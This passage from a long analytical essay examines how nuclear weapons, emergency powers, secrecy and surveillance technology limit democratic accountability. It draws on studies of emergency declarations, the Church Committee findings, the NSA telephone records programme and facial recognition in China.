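Her argument is most convincing on first strikes. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, reform proposals now focus on preventing an unwise first strike, where speed is the weakest excuse for bypassing democratic control. Michael Krepon objects, in Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016), that crises can leave too little time for democratic procedure and that a legislative ban on first use might be unhelpful. But in a crisis like the one American planners imagined in 1985, a few members of Congress could have met several times.

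A better objection is that if the president needed other people's consent to use nuclear weapons, an ally under attack might doubt American protection. That may be a good reason to let the president decide alone, but it is a strategic reason and doesn't depend on speed. Truman gave a similar reason for refusing to let Britain restrict his use of the bomb, at a time when bombers took days to prepare.

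Waiting is riskier when the decision is whether to retaliate. Experts cited by Knight-Boyle estimate that a president would have less than ten minutes to decide before losing some of the ability to respond. Critics object to this haste, but defenders of the present system reply that many American weapons would survive an attack, so the president does not have to fire on a warning. If they are right, the case for letting one person decide alone is weaker, because the president would have time to consult others. Van Buuren admits that delayed retaliation is less certain, and a country that fears invasion after a nuclear strike may not want to take that risk.

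### Secrecy and the bluff

Van Buuren also considers how secrecy affects representative control. Once two states can destroy each other, carrying out a nuclear threat is rarely in either state's interest. Leaders who would never carry out such a threat therefore have to pretend that they would.

Suppose three candidates stand for president. Alvarez would fire nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked, Brandt would keep them but never fire them, and Costa would dismantle them. Brandt's policy works only if the enemy believes she would fire, so she has to make the same speeches as Alvarez. Voters can choose between keeping and dismantling the weapons, but those who want a president who is bluffing cannot tell which candidate that is. If Alvarez wins with their votes and later fires the weapons, they did not consent to that by voting for him.

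Van Buuren proposes that a state rely on the existence of its weapons to deter enemies and stop promising to use them. Its citizens could then discuss openly when, if ever, a leader should fire. This is the least convincing of her proposed changes, because citizens would have to be confident that their government would never fire while enemies who read the same newspapers still feared that it might. She accepts that people would find this hard to believe in.

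States can disclose the cost and general purpose of their nuclear arsenals more easily than the exact location of a submarine, which must stay hidden if the submarine is to survive, or bomb designs, which would help other states build their own. States with the same technology differ widely in what they disclose. American law requires the Pentagon to give Congress an unclassified description of the president's guidance on nuclear use, while Israel publishes nothing and India hides the cost of its arsenal. Born and colleagues consider it unproven that publishing the general aims of nuclear policy would endanger national security.

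Robert Dahl was already worried about secrecy in 1953, before any country had an intercontinental missile. In an essay that Arms Control Wonk excerpts, he wrote that secrecy had put decisions of enormous importance into the hands of a few people. He thought this might be only a passing adjustment by a healthy democracy, but it has lasted for more than seventy years.

### What no strategy can change

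Some of the limits would remain, van Buuren argues, even if a state gave up rapid retaliation and most of its secrets.

Citizens cannot stop a nuclear war after it begins, because it needs only a few officers and can be over in minutes. Conventional wars need soldiers, factories and years of effort, so people can resist them by dodging the draft, striking or deserting.

The war may also destroy every institution that could judge the leader who started it. In Bovens's terms, the actor might survive in a bunker with no forum left to answer to. A country that has lost most of its people may be unable to recover its democracy the way a country defeated in a conventional war might when the occupiers leave. Even if a court survived, it might be unable to establish who had fired first.

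Lastly, nuclear weapons threaten people all over the world, and almost none of them can vote in the state that owns the weapons. The largest protests in Dutch history against nuclear weapons took place in the early 1980s, but the weapons on Dutch soil were still replaced in secret. Van Buuren concludes from all this that nuclear weapons can never be fully compatible with democracy, although states could control them much more democratically than they do.

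Some of these limits depend more on the weapon itself than others. The speed comes from the missile rather than the warhead. In 1948 a single American bomber could take up to five days to get off the ground, and a bomber crew can turn back. A country could give up fast missiles and keep its bombs, but it would still have only minutes to respond to an attack if its enemies kept their missiles.

The point about foreigners also depends partly on how the world is organised. Many decisions of powerful states, such as starting a conventional war, harm people who have no vote there. If a policy is democratic only when everyone it affects can vote on it, very little foreign policy is democratic. Nuclear weapons are an extreme case, though consultation can reduce the problem slightly. In 1958, Britain and the United States agreed on a procedure for deciding jointly on nuclear use as far as circumstances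 allowed.

A nuclear war against an opponent who can retaliate in kind could destroy the voters and institutions to whom a president answers. Of the limits on democratic accountability, this one comes most directly from the weapon itself. It makes control before the decision more important, because there may be none afterwards, and it is a reason not to treat the next election as a sufficient check on a president's power to launch.

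### Scarry's two brakes on war

Elaine Scarry bases her objection on the American constitution. In Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy*, she says the constitution puts two checks on war. Congress has to declare it, and enough citizens have to be willing to fight it. As an example of the second, she points out that 250,000 soldiers deserted from the Southern armies during the American Civil War, which helped decide the result. She argues that nuclear weapons remove both checks because they are "out-of-ratio" weapons, which let a very small number of people kill a very large number.

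Scarry notes that Congress has not formally declared war since the invention of the atomic bomb, and she believes that losing this responsibility has weakened Congress in general. The timing suggests a link to nuclear weapons, but the speed of missiles cannot explain why Congress never declared war in Korea or Vietnam. Those wars were conventional and lasted for years, so legislators had plenty of time to vote. Congress could take back this check on going to war.

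Her constitutional argument also applies more strongly to a first strike than to retaliation. If an enemy has already attacked, the country is at war whether or not Congress has declared it. A first strike in peacetime would start a war, and the constitution gives that decision to Congress. Even Knight-Boyle, who describes the president's power as very broad, finds considerable legal ambiguity about a first strike without a declared war.

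The check that soldiers once provided would be much harder to restore. The air force could require votes from more than two crews to launch missiles, but this would give a few more officers a veto without giving the public one. Scarry proposes bringing back the military draft, which would give the public more influence over conventional wars but would not make a missile launch depend on the public's consent.

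### Slocombe's defence of civilian control

Walter Slocombe, under secretary of defense for policy from 1994 to 2001, thinks critics pay too much attention to the button. Slocombe (2006) argues in *Democratic Civilian Control of Nuclear Weapons* that giving the launch decision to an elected leader is a form of democratic control. Voters choose the president, who remains answerable to Congress. The system has to ensure that nobody fires without the president's authority, and that the weapons always fire when he gives it. Both requirements are demanding because a submarine near the American coast could hit Washington within five or six minutes.

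Most nuclear decisions are much slower, and elected civilians take part in them. Congress votes on the money for missiles, submarines and warheads. It repeatedly resisted funding a warhead for destroying deeply buried targets, although it was generally receptive to military requests. It has also required the executive to review nuclear strategy and report the results.

Civilians influence the war plans as well. The president issues a directive on strategy, and the secretary of defense turns it into more detailed guidance. Military planners then choose targets and assign weapons to them, and the secretary must approve the plan each year. During the Cold War, civilian leaders typically wanted a wider range of options, including small attacks, while the military wanted certainty that an attack would work.

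This answers the claim that generals run American nuclear policy, but it is less reassuring about accountability to the public. Slocombe admits that only a handful of officers and even fewer civilians know the details of the attack plan. Senior members of the armed services committees hear about the president's directive, but Congress does not receive the document. Slocombe also admits that no country has ever acquired nuclear weapons after a meaningful public debate. Building a bomb takes years, so lack of time cannot explain this. West Germany and Japan discussed the question much more openly before deciding not to build one.

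Born and colleagues also reach a mixed verdict, calling the United States a genuine but imperfect model of civilian control in which Congress has real power over budgets but little over doctrine, deployment or use. Legislatures elsewhere usually have less power. Russian members of parliament, for example, can examine the annual weapons programme, but secrecy laws prevent them from asking outside experts about it.

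Elections are also a weak check on decisions that voters do not hear about. Scarry lists nine occasions on which presidents from Eisenhower to Nixon considered using nuclear weapons or came close to it. The public knew about only one of them at the time, the Cuban missile crisis, and learned about the others 30 or 40 years later. By then nobody could vote against the president responsible. She suggests presidents should report each year how often they considered a nuclear option. A report after a crisis would not slow a launch, though it might reveal to an enemy which threats were serious.

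### Did the bomb spare democracies something worse?

Another defence, which Van Buuren attributes to Aaron Friedberg and Josef Joffe, is that nuclear weapons protected democracy at home. Without them, democracies might have had to fight one conventional war after another to survive, and the constant effort could have pushed them towards military rule. Deudney's concession supports this. He thinks full despotism did not develop partly because deterrence never required the mass mobilisation of the earlier industrial wars.

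It is hard to test what would have happened without the bomb, but having it clearly did not guarantee an end to the draft or lasting elected government. The United States drafted young men until 1973, almost three decades after Hiroshima. Pakistan built its arsenal while alternating between elected governments and military rule. Scarry would also object to treating smaller armies as purely a gain, because a government that needs fewer soldiers needs less consent from its citizens.

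Even if the argument is correct, it supports owning nuclear weapons rather than any particular way of controlling them. A country could have the smaller army and still require the president to consult others before a first strike.

### Separating requirements from preferences

Nuclear weapons therefore restrict democratic control, but much less than the usual arrangements do. It helps to ask whether the technology would require each restriction under any strategy, or whether the restriction results from a strategy or institution that a government chose.

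| Restriction | Main reason for it | Could a state relax it? |
|---|---|---|
| One person can order a first strike | Freedom of action and the credibility of promises to allies | Yes, there may be days to consult others |
| One person can order retaliation within minutes | The wish for a prompt and certain response | Yes, by retaliating later, but with less certainty |
| Leaders hide when they would really fire | The belief that a bluff must look genuine | Perhaps, if the weapons deter simply by existing |
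| Governments hide costs and general policy | Mostly habit and political convenience | Yes, and some already disclose much more than others |
| Governments hide designs and submarine positions | Preventing the spread of weapons and attacks on them | Hardly at all |
| A few people can cause irreversible destruction | The power of the weapon | No, except by disarming |
| Most potential victims have no vote | The reach of the weapon, in a world of separate states | Only slightly, through consultation |

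Governments usually describe their preferences as requirements, so outsiders need evidence that doesn't depend on a government's word. They can check whether a restriction is older than the reason given for it. Presidential control, for example, is older than fast missiles, so the speed of missiles cannot fully explain it. Outsiders can also look at states that have the same technology and manage without the supposed requirement, as India does without immediate retaliation. Looking at each decision separately also helps, because a real need for speed at launch doesn't apply to setting a budget or deciding to build the weapon.

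A restriction on democratic control may still be justified even if it turns out to be a preference rather than a technical necessity. A policy of retaliating later could tempt an enemy to attack, and a state cannot choose how fast its rivals' missiles fly. But the government then has to show which danger the restriction prevents and what would be lost by relaxing it, rather than simply point to the technology.

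The interior minister's sealed order would only partly pass this test. The danger to the water plants explains the haste and the secrecy about the weakness. But the program doesn't require the ministry to hide its list of favoured customers from a judge, or to keep the order in force after the repairs are complete.

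## Does repression follow, and is it undone?

One-person control of nuclear weapons did not spread to the rest of government, but critics fear that governments will turn other exceptional powers on their own citizens and then refuse to give them up. Most of the statistical evidence on this comes from declared states of emergency, because researchers can date and count them.

### Emergencies and democratic erosion

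In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), Lührmann and Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democracy was 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. They measured erosion using V-Dem, a database for which more than 3,000 experts rate countries' elections, rights and checks on the executive. They explained the method of an earlier version of the study in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). They used the ratings to identify 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. They then matched these cases with records of declared emergencies and compared democracies with and without an emergency, allowing for influences such as economic development and inequality.

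The 75 per cent is a relative increase. If erosion began in 2 per cent of ordinary years, it would begin in 3.5 per cent of emergency years, and the great majority of emergencies would still pass without it.

*When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), the earlier version of the study, put the increase at 59 per cent. It covered the same number of countries over the same period, so the rise to 75 per cent probably comes from revisions to the data or the statistical model. Because the figure changed this much between versions, it is better evidence of the direction of the link than of its size.

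The more serious doubt is whether emergencies cause the erosion, since leaders who already mean to weaken democracy may be more likely to declare them. Suppose that, in 1,000 years of democratic government, leaders with that aim hold power for 200. They bring about erosion in one year out of ten, whether or not they declare an emergency, and other leaders never cause it. Suppose also that they declare emergencies in 30 per cent of their years, against 17.5 per cent for other leaders.

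| Invented figures | Emergency | No emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Years under leaders who want to weaken democracy | 60 | 140 |
| Years under other leaders | 140 | 660 |
| Years in which democracy erodes | 6 | 14 |
| Share of years with erosion | 3% | 1.75% |

Erosion looks 71 per cent more likely under an emergency, although the emergencies caused none of it. Controlling for wealth and inequality would not remove this misleading association, because neither measures what a leader intends. Lührmann and Rooney recognised the problem in 2019, when they compared an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. They also reported that 86 per cent of the democracies where an emergency coincided with a significant decline later collapsed. But most democracies that begin to decline collapse anyway, so the emergency may have added little.

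Natural disasters offer a partial test of whether emergency powers damage democracy in themselves, because leaders don't choose when disasters happen. Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, studied established democracies between 1973 and 2018. Emergencies declared over natural disasters had no association with democratic decline, while those declared over domestic man-made events did. This suggests that the powers are not corrosive in themselves, but disaster emergencies are often local and brief, and the power to close roads leaves less room for abuse than the power to detain people. Peltz also found abuse less likely where the country had an independent high court and opposition parties able to investigate the government. This finding gives some indirect support to Ackerman's plan to put the opposition in charge of the oversight committees.

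*Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict* examines the emergency rules of democracies since 1816 and finds that stronger powers give leaders an incentive to provoke international conflict. To separate cause from effect, it uses the level of detail in a country's constitution, which helps determine how strong the emergency powers are and should have little other connection with war. If that assumption holds, stronger emergency powers can make war more likely.

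### Repression after terrorist attacks

In *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020) studied repression after terrorist attacks in 79 countries with Western-style constitutions. They compared governments that declared a state of emergency after an attack with governments that did not. Repression generally rose substantially after a declaration.

The worst attacks probably produce both an emergency and a crackdown, so part of the difference may come from the attack rather than the emergency. A companion study, *Terrorism and Emergency Constitutions in the Muslim World* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022), is less open to this objection. It found that governments were more likely to step up repression after terrorism where the constitution gave them more discretion in emergencies. A constitution is normally older than the attack, so the attack cannot explain how much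 discretion the constitution gives. However, most of these governments were autocratic, and a democracy with similar emergency powers might behave differently.

The 2020 study also found that governments declared fewer emergencies in election years, presumably because they expected voters to disapprove. This supports Posner and Vermeule's view that elections restrain the executive, but suggests the restraint is weaker when the next election is far away.

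### Five democracies that declined

The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective*, published in March 2026, examines South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey, each of which had at least 15 consecutive years of democracy before its decline. The study shows how leaders used emergencies, but it cannot show how often emergencies lead to democratic decline because it includes only countries that declined.

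Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary rewrote the country's rules on emergencies early in its rule. From 2015 it declared successive emergencies over migration, Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine, sometimes with several in force at once. Many of the powers had nothing to do with the crisis. Posner and Vermeule say that a power that lasts only as long as the danger is not a ratchet. Each of these dangers was real, but the government kept its power after all but the latest had passed, by finding a new reason whenever an old one no longer applied.

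Turkey's government declared an emergency after a failed coup in 2016. According to Good Authority, the government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups. The emergency formally ended in 2018, but by then a new constitution, adopted while the government restricted political activity, let President Erdoğan keep ruling by decree. A count of declared emergencies alone would wrongly show a return to normal in 2018.

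During India's emergency of 1975 to 1977, Indira Gandhi's government jailed opponents and amended the constitution to stop courts from reviewing emergency declarations. She then called an election and lost, and her successors reversed the amendment. The Israel Democracy Institute finds that Narendra Modi's government has used formal emergency powers mainly against states run by the opposition. The government has also relied on presidential orders and counterterrorism laws, which have much the same effect without an emergency declaration. Cole makes a similar complaint about the United States, where most detentions after the 2001 attacks relied on ordinary law.

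South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-Yeol, declared martial law on the evening of 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Crowds gathered outside, staff delayed the soldiers, and some in the security forces hesitated. Enough legislators reached the chamber to vote the declaration down before morning, and Yoon was later removed from office.

### Atomic secrecy and its victims

Governments can usually control a technology without declaring an emergency. Under the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret as soon as anyone produces it, even if no official has classified it. The promise was that secrecy would keep other countries from getting the bomb, which would make nuclear war less likely.

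The secrecy soon covered medical experiments too. Between April 1945 and July 1947, doctors working for the bomb programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how fast the body gets rid of it, so that they could set safety limits for workers. President Clinton appointed an Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments in 1994 to examine the records. Its *Final Report* (1995) concluded that, with one exception, the patients did not appear to have known that they were part of an experiment that could not benefit them. The doctors had meant to choose people who would soon die, but they misjudged several. One man they believed had stomach cancer actually had an ulcer and lived another twenty years.

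In April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood, writing for the new Atomic Energy Commission, told staff not to release any document about experiments on humans that might adversely affect public opinion or lead to lawsuits, and to mark such papers secret. The commission was using secrecy, a power it held for national defence, to protect itself from the people its programme had injured.

The advisory committee found that government researchers studied uranium miners who were breathing radon at levels already known to be hazardous, and that the government neither made the mine owners ventilate the mines nor properly warned the miners. At least several hundred miners died of lung cancer.

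Secrecy also gave officials a way to punish dissent. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first bombs, advised the government in 1949 against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. In December 1953 the commission suspended his security clearance, and the next spring a three-man board heard the case against him. The board's lawyer could use secret files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see, and the FBI was listening to his conversations with his lawyers. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the commission upheld the result by four to one. Other scientists could see that they might also lose their clearances if they disagreed with the government.

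Both wrongs came to light slowly. In 1986 a congressional report described the plutonium injections, but it had little effect. In 1993 the reporter Eileen Welsome named some of the patients, and the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, then opened the files. In 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million in compensation for 12 of the people injected with radioactive substances, nearly all of whom had died. Oppenheimer died in 1967. In 2022 the energy secretary Jennifer Granholm cancelled the decision against him, saying that the commission had broken its own rules.

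The rule that made nuclear information secret from the start is still law. It may well have been right for bomb designs. But a judge or a cleared committee of Congress could have read the medical files in 1947 without learning how to build a bomb.

### What the Church Committee found

In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the American intelligence agencies. It found that in August 1945 the army had persuaded three telegraph companies to go on handing over copies of international telegrams, as they had during the war. No court ever approved the arrangement. When the companies worried in 1947 that they were breaking the law, the secretary of defense assured them that the Truman administration would not prosecute. The National Security Agency later took over the arrangement and ran it until May 1975. In its last years, analysts examined about 150,000 telegrams a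 month.

The original purpose was foreign intelligence, but between 1967 and 1973 the agency also searched the traffic for about 1,650 American names supplied by the FBI, the CIA and other agencies. Some were suspected drug traffickers, but others opposed the war in Vietnam. The agency left its own name off the reports to hide where they came from. Records declassified in 2013 show that the targets included Martin Luther King, Muhammad Ali and Church himself.

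The CIA opened nearly a quarter of a million letters between 1953 and 1973 and built an index of about 1.5 million names from them. The FBI hid microphones in Martin Luther King Jr.'s hotel rooms. In 1964 it sent him a recording with an anonymous letter, which he read as urging him to kill himself.

Every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Richard Nixon's had let the agencies gather essentially political intelligence, so the problem was not confined to one president or party. It also did not involve the technical questions on which Posner and Vermeule think judges are weakest. A judge who saw the list of names could have asked why a boxer was on it without understanding how the agency sorted telegrams.

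Congress responded with permanent intelligence committees and, in 1978, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The act requires the government to get a warrant from a special court before it taps the communications of suspected foreign agents inside the United States. The court sits in secret and normally hears only the government's side. In Bovens's terms, the law created a forum for decisions that previously had none, without requiring the government to reveal its targets to the public.

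### The plutonium forecasts

While Church's committee was at work, others were predicting that fuelling reactors with plutonium, a technology that barely existed, would lead to the same abuses. Engineers expected the world to run short of uranium and planned to use plutonium recovered from spent fuel. Trucks and trains would carry tonnes of it between plants, and a few kilograms are enough for a bomb.

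Russell Ayres argued in *Policing Plutonium* (1975), an article in a Harvard law journal, that using plutonium for energy would give governments a rational reason to spy on civilians. American courts had been sceptical of claims that national security required such spying, but they would find these claims much harder to reject once the alternative might be a terrorist with a nuclear weapon. If someone stole plutonium, he thought, the case for searching the whole country would be overwhelming. His argument applies even to a well-meaning government, because each measure would be a reasonable response to a danger that the government's own energy policy had created.

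A British royal commission under the physicist Brian Flowers reached a similar view in *Nuclear Power and the Environment* (1976). It expected the security services to use informers, tap telephones, check bank accounts and open mail to watch people who might plan to steal plutonium. Its greatest fear was that surveillance would grow gradually as the amount of plutonium increased. The commission wanted governments to weigh this before they committed to plutonium, because they could hardly relax the policing afterwards.

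Little of this happened. In 1977 President Carter put off commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely, mainly to discourage other countries from making bombs. Uranium stayed cheap, and the United States did not develop a plutonium economy even after President Reagan lifted the ban. Britain gave its atomic energy police wider powers to carry guns in 1976 and went on separating plutonium for decades. It accumulated about 140 tonnes in guarded stores but never built the fleet of plutonium reactors that the commission had in mind.

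The American case cannot test the forecast because the condition it depended on was never met. France is a better test, as it has used recycled plutonium in ordinary power reactors since 1987. It vets nuclear workers and guards shipments heavily, but it has not put its population under general surveillance for that reason. Ayres and the Flowers commission seem to have overestimated how far policing would spread beyond the people who handle the material. Plutonium is scarce, radioactive and confined to a few sites, so a state can watch those sites. The forecast would better fit something like Bostrom's easy nukes, where the dangerous ingredients are in every home.

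### Facial recognition in China

China built the kind of surveillance that the forecasters feared, but plutonium played no part in it. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether facial recognition helps the Chinese state suppress dissent, and whether suppressing dissent helps the companies that sell the technology. It combined news records of 9,267 local incidents between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government purchasing contracts, of which 28,023 were between security agencies, such as local police, and facial-recognition firms. One 2018 contract, from Heilongjiang province, was for a system to cover at least 30 million people.

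When incidents in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), police purchases of the technology rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases hardly changed before the incidents.

It is harder to show that the technology works. Places with frequent unrest buy more of it, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of unrest. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to address this problem. When there were protests elsewhere in China, local conditions such as rain and thunder influenced whether people in a given prefecture also protested. The researchers then tested if weather that usually brings people out to protest had less effect where the police already owned more of the technology.

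Favourable weather increased unrest less where police had more AI. At an average level of police AI, a one-standard-deviation rise in favourable weather increased unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. With one standard deviation more police AI, the increase was about 0.69, a quarter less. The reduction was more than half where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone made no difference.

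AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools showed no significant effect, which counts against the explanation that well-run cities both buy more technology and give people less to protest about. The result is still imprecise. In the basic version, the reduction of a quarter is significant only at the 10 per cent level, though adding a control for population strengthens it. The researchers also used the weather to test whether unrest causes the purchases, and got estimates of 0.35 to 0.38. These depended partly on how the data were randomly divided. Over 100 random divisions, the median estimate was 0.24, much closer to the simple comparison.

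Only about a quarter of the incidents counted as "unrest" were protests. The rest were demands, such as calls for aid or a change of policy, and threats, which include boycotts and expressions of dissent. Much of what the police were preventing was speech, so a fall in these numbers does not mean that public order improved.

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a later paper presented at a conference in August 2026, found a similar pattern. It used 8.2 million street photographs to map cameras and linked them to 136,330 protests. Cities with facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras without facial recognition discouraged protest only within about 200 metres, and may have moved some of it nearby. The paper suggests that cameras make people careful, while facial recognition lets the police find organisers before a protest starts. These findings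 are associations, but they come from a different method and a much larger set of protests than the earlier evidence.

Economists could download records of the purchases, but the public cannot find out whom the software picks out or on what evidence. A police system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform reportedly checks people's behaviour for signs of instability, and *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) notes that officers sometimes act on uncertain probabilities. Photographs in BTA's *China US Digital Cage* show how one family in Jiangsu province lives under surveillance. The father, Yang Guoliang, is a petitioner, someone who takes complaints to the authorities. Police set up a post across the street with cameras pointed at the house, and the family hung curtains to block their view. The authorities have since detained his daughter.

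China had little democratic accountability to give up, and Beraja and colleagues do not claim that its political order rests mainly on AI. But two of their other findings matter for democracies. Companies that won a security contract after unrest produced about 10 more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly half, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Repression in one place therefore helped to fund better tools that other governments could buy. Police departments that bought the technology then hired fewer officers, with a larger share of them in desk jobs. Martial law in Seoul failed partly because some of the people who had to enforce it held back, and a government that needs fewer people to enforce its orders has less reason to fear that.

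### Which powers governments gave up

Posner and Vermeule objected that the ratchet theory lacks a mechanism. Benmelech and Monteiro (2026) partly answer this objection in *War and Democratic Backsliding*. They compared countries involved in 135 armed conflicts since 1948, most of them civil wars, with countries that stayed at peace over the same years. Democracy scores fell by about 3 per cent when a conflict began and kept falling for eight years, although the median conflict lasted only three. After ten years, they were 13 per cent below those of the peaceful countries.

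The objection about scheming leaders applies less here, because democracy had been improving slightly in these countries before the fighting. It then declined through censorship, purges of judges, limits on association and suspended constitutions. Replacing judges removes some of the people who could have made a government give its powers back, which may be the missing explanation for why it keeps them. Countries that became less democratic did not win more often, so the demands of war do not seem to explain the decline.

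Benmelech and Monteiro found a lasting decline after first conflicts and civil wars, in ethnically divided societies, and where the government won. They found none after wars between states, after repeated conflicts, or where the government lost. Because the United States appears in their data only twice, their results do little to disprove Posner and Vermeule's claim about American history, but they are strong evidence against applying it to other countries.

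American emergency declarations tend to last. *Understanding Emergency Declarations* (UCF Global Perspectives, 2025) counts 89 since the National Emergencies Act of 1976, many of which have continued for years. Constitutional emergency clauses last even longer. *The Determinants of Emergency Constitutions*, in an early draft (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2015), found 17 countries that had dropped their emergency clauses, and all except Austria later adopted new ones. But an unused clause harms few people, so this is weak evidence about powers in use.

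The individual cases went both ways:

| Power | What became of it | What seems to have decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Martial law in South Korea, 2024 | Ended within hours | Members of parliament could still meet and vote |
| India's ban on court review of emergencies, 1975 | Reversed after the 1977 election | The government held an election and lost |
| Interception of American telegrams, 1945 | Stopped in 1975, with a warrant law in 1978 | Senators obtained the files |
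| Secrecy about American radiation experiments, 1947 | Files opened in the 1990s | A reporter named victims and a minister cooperated |
| Emergency decrees in Turkey, 2016 | Made permanent in a new constitution | The government had already jailed or dismissed many opponents |
| Emergency rule in Hungary, from 2015 | Renewed for one crisis after another | The governing party could rewrite the rules |
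| American national emergencies | Many still in force | The president renews them and can veto their end |
| Police facial recognition in China | Expanded | Nobody outside the ruling party can stop it |

In each reversal, people outside the executive had found out what the government was doing and still had the means to act, whether a vote, a subpoena or a newspaper. Someone also had to be willing to use the information, as the neglect of the 1986 congressional report shows. In Turkey and Hungary, the government weakened the outside bodies before they could use what they knew. The seriousness of the original danger does not distinguish the powers that ended from those that lasted. The Soviet Union was as dangerous in 1978 as it had been in 1970, and Congress still imposed a warrant requirement.

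Eight cases are too few to prove a rule. The list also omits any secret power that nobody discovered, so the true record is probably worse.

The speed of a reversal matters as much as the final result. South Koreans got their rights back overnight, while the telegram programme ran for thirty years and Oppenheimer's vindication took sixty-eight. All three can be counted as reversals, but only the first came soon enough to help most of the people who had been in danger.

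The reforms of the 1970s also left the equipment in place. The National Security Agency could still intercept messages, and needed a warrant for only some of them. In October 2001 President Bush secretly authorised it to intercept certain international communications of people in the United States without a warrant. He also authorised other programmes, including the bulk collection of telephone records. Newspapers revealed the warrantless interception in 2005. In 2008 Congress changed the law so that, for surveillance aimed at foreigners abroad, the special court approves general rules rather than each target, even when Americans are on the other end of the line. The agency kept much of the power it had taken in secret, but a court now oversaw how it was used.

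## Does less accountable control make people safer?

People who accept less accountable control can seldom check whether it made them safer, because the government that promised to protect them also holds the records of what it prevented. One exception is the telephone records programme that President Bush started in secret in October 2001 to prevent another catastrophic terrorist attack. A board with access to the secret files later examined whether the programme had helped.

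### Telephone records and terrorist plots

The National Security Agency collected records of nearly every call that certain American telephone companies handled. The records showed which numbers were connected, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Analysts started with a number they linked to terrorism, looked up every number in contact with it, and could repeat the search on the new numbers twice more. If each number has 75 new contacts, the third step alone reaches 75 × 75 × 75, or about 422,000 numbers.

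For more than four years the programme's only basis was the president's orders. In 2006 the government persuaded the special surveillance court to approve it under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI demand business records relevant to an investigation. The government argued that all the records were relevant because analysts needed the whole collection to find the few suspicious calls in it. Section 215 was public, but the court's interpretation of it was secret. According to *PCLOB on NSA metadata collection* (2014), the court renewed its order about every ninety days. Its first opinion explaining why the law allowed the programme came in August 2013, two months after leaks by the contractor Edward Snowden made the programme public.

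The programme therefore had a forum in Bovens's sense, but the judges had to decide only whether the collection was lawful, not whether it worked.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small executive-branch agency whose members can read secret files, did ask whether the telephone records programme worked. Congress made the board independent in 2007, but it had no chairman until May 2013. In its *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014), the board could not identify "a single instance" of a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The programme came closest to a success when it helped identify a man who had sent money to an armed group in Somalia. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him without the programme.

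EPIC's *Oversight Board Calls for End of NSA Telephone Records Program* (2014) reports that the board's members agreed unanimously that the programme had not proven useful for identifying unknown terrorists or plots, but only a majority concluded that Section 215 did not permit it. Rachel Brand, one of two members who dissented from parts of the report, argued that a preventive programme needs a longer trial. She had a point, because the board looked at only about seven years. If the programme made a decisive difference once a year on average, the chance of seven years without a success would be about 0.1 per cent. If it did so once a decade, the chance would be about 50 per cent. The record therefore rules out a programme that often stopped attacks, but not one that could stop an attack on rare occasions.

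A year later, the government had still not followed the board's advice (Kayyali, 2015). In June 2015 Congress voted to end bulk collection, and the collection stopped that November. After that, the companies kept the records, and the agency needed a court order to search them for particular numbers. The evidence that the programme achieved little had been in the agency's own files for years, but nobody with a reason to doubt the programme could read them.

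### Emergency powers and natural disasters

Terrorist plots are rare and secret, which makes it hard to measure what extra powers achieve against them. Floods and earthquakes provide a better test because they are frequent, and governments do not cause them in order to gain power. *Emergencies* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022) used them to test whether stronger emergency powers limit the damage from a catastrophe.

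The researchers studied up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, counting only years in which disasters affected at least one person in a thousand. They compared death tolls where disasters had affected similar numbers of people, allowing for differences in population, income, trade, region and type of government. They scored the two halves of their six-part index of emergency powers separately. One half measures how easily a government can declare an emergency, and the other what it gains by doing so.

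More people died in countries whose constitutions gave the government more power in an emergency. How easily the government could declare an emergency made no clear difference overall, but countries whose constitutions allowed many grounds for declaring one had more deaths in disasters such as earthquakes.

Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected this, since the usual reason for granting these powers is to speed up rescue. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments neglect relief while using disasters as a pretext to increase their power. They found some signs of this. Where constitutions gave the executive more power, larger disasters led to more abuses such as torture and killing, and to more government spending and regulation. Their later finding that permissive clauses raised the risk of unlawful emergencies during the pandemic also fits this explanation. They add that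 a powerful executive may hinder private relief.

Another possible explanation is that countries that suffer many disasters give their governments more power, but Bjørnskov and Voigt found almost no connection between the two. A harder problem is that they mostly compare different countries, rather than the same country before and after a constitutional change. Countries with generous emergency clauses may also have worse hospitals or weaker buildings, and controlling for national income would not fully account for those differences.

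The figures for people affected may also be misleading. Suppose earthquakes in two countries each affect 100,000 people and kill 500. One government reports this accurately. The other reports all the deaths, which are harder to hide than damaged houses, but only 50,000 people affected. The second country appears to lose 1 per cent of those affected instead of 0.5 per cent, although its rescuers did equally well. A government that hid deaths would make its death rate look too low.

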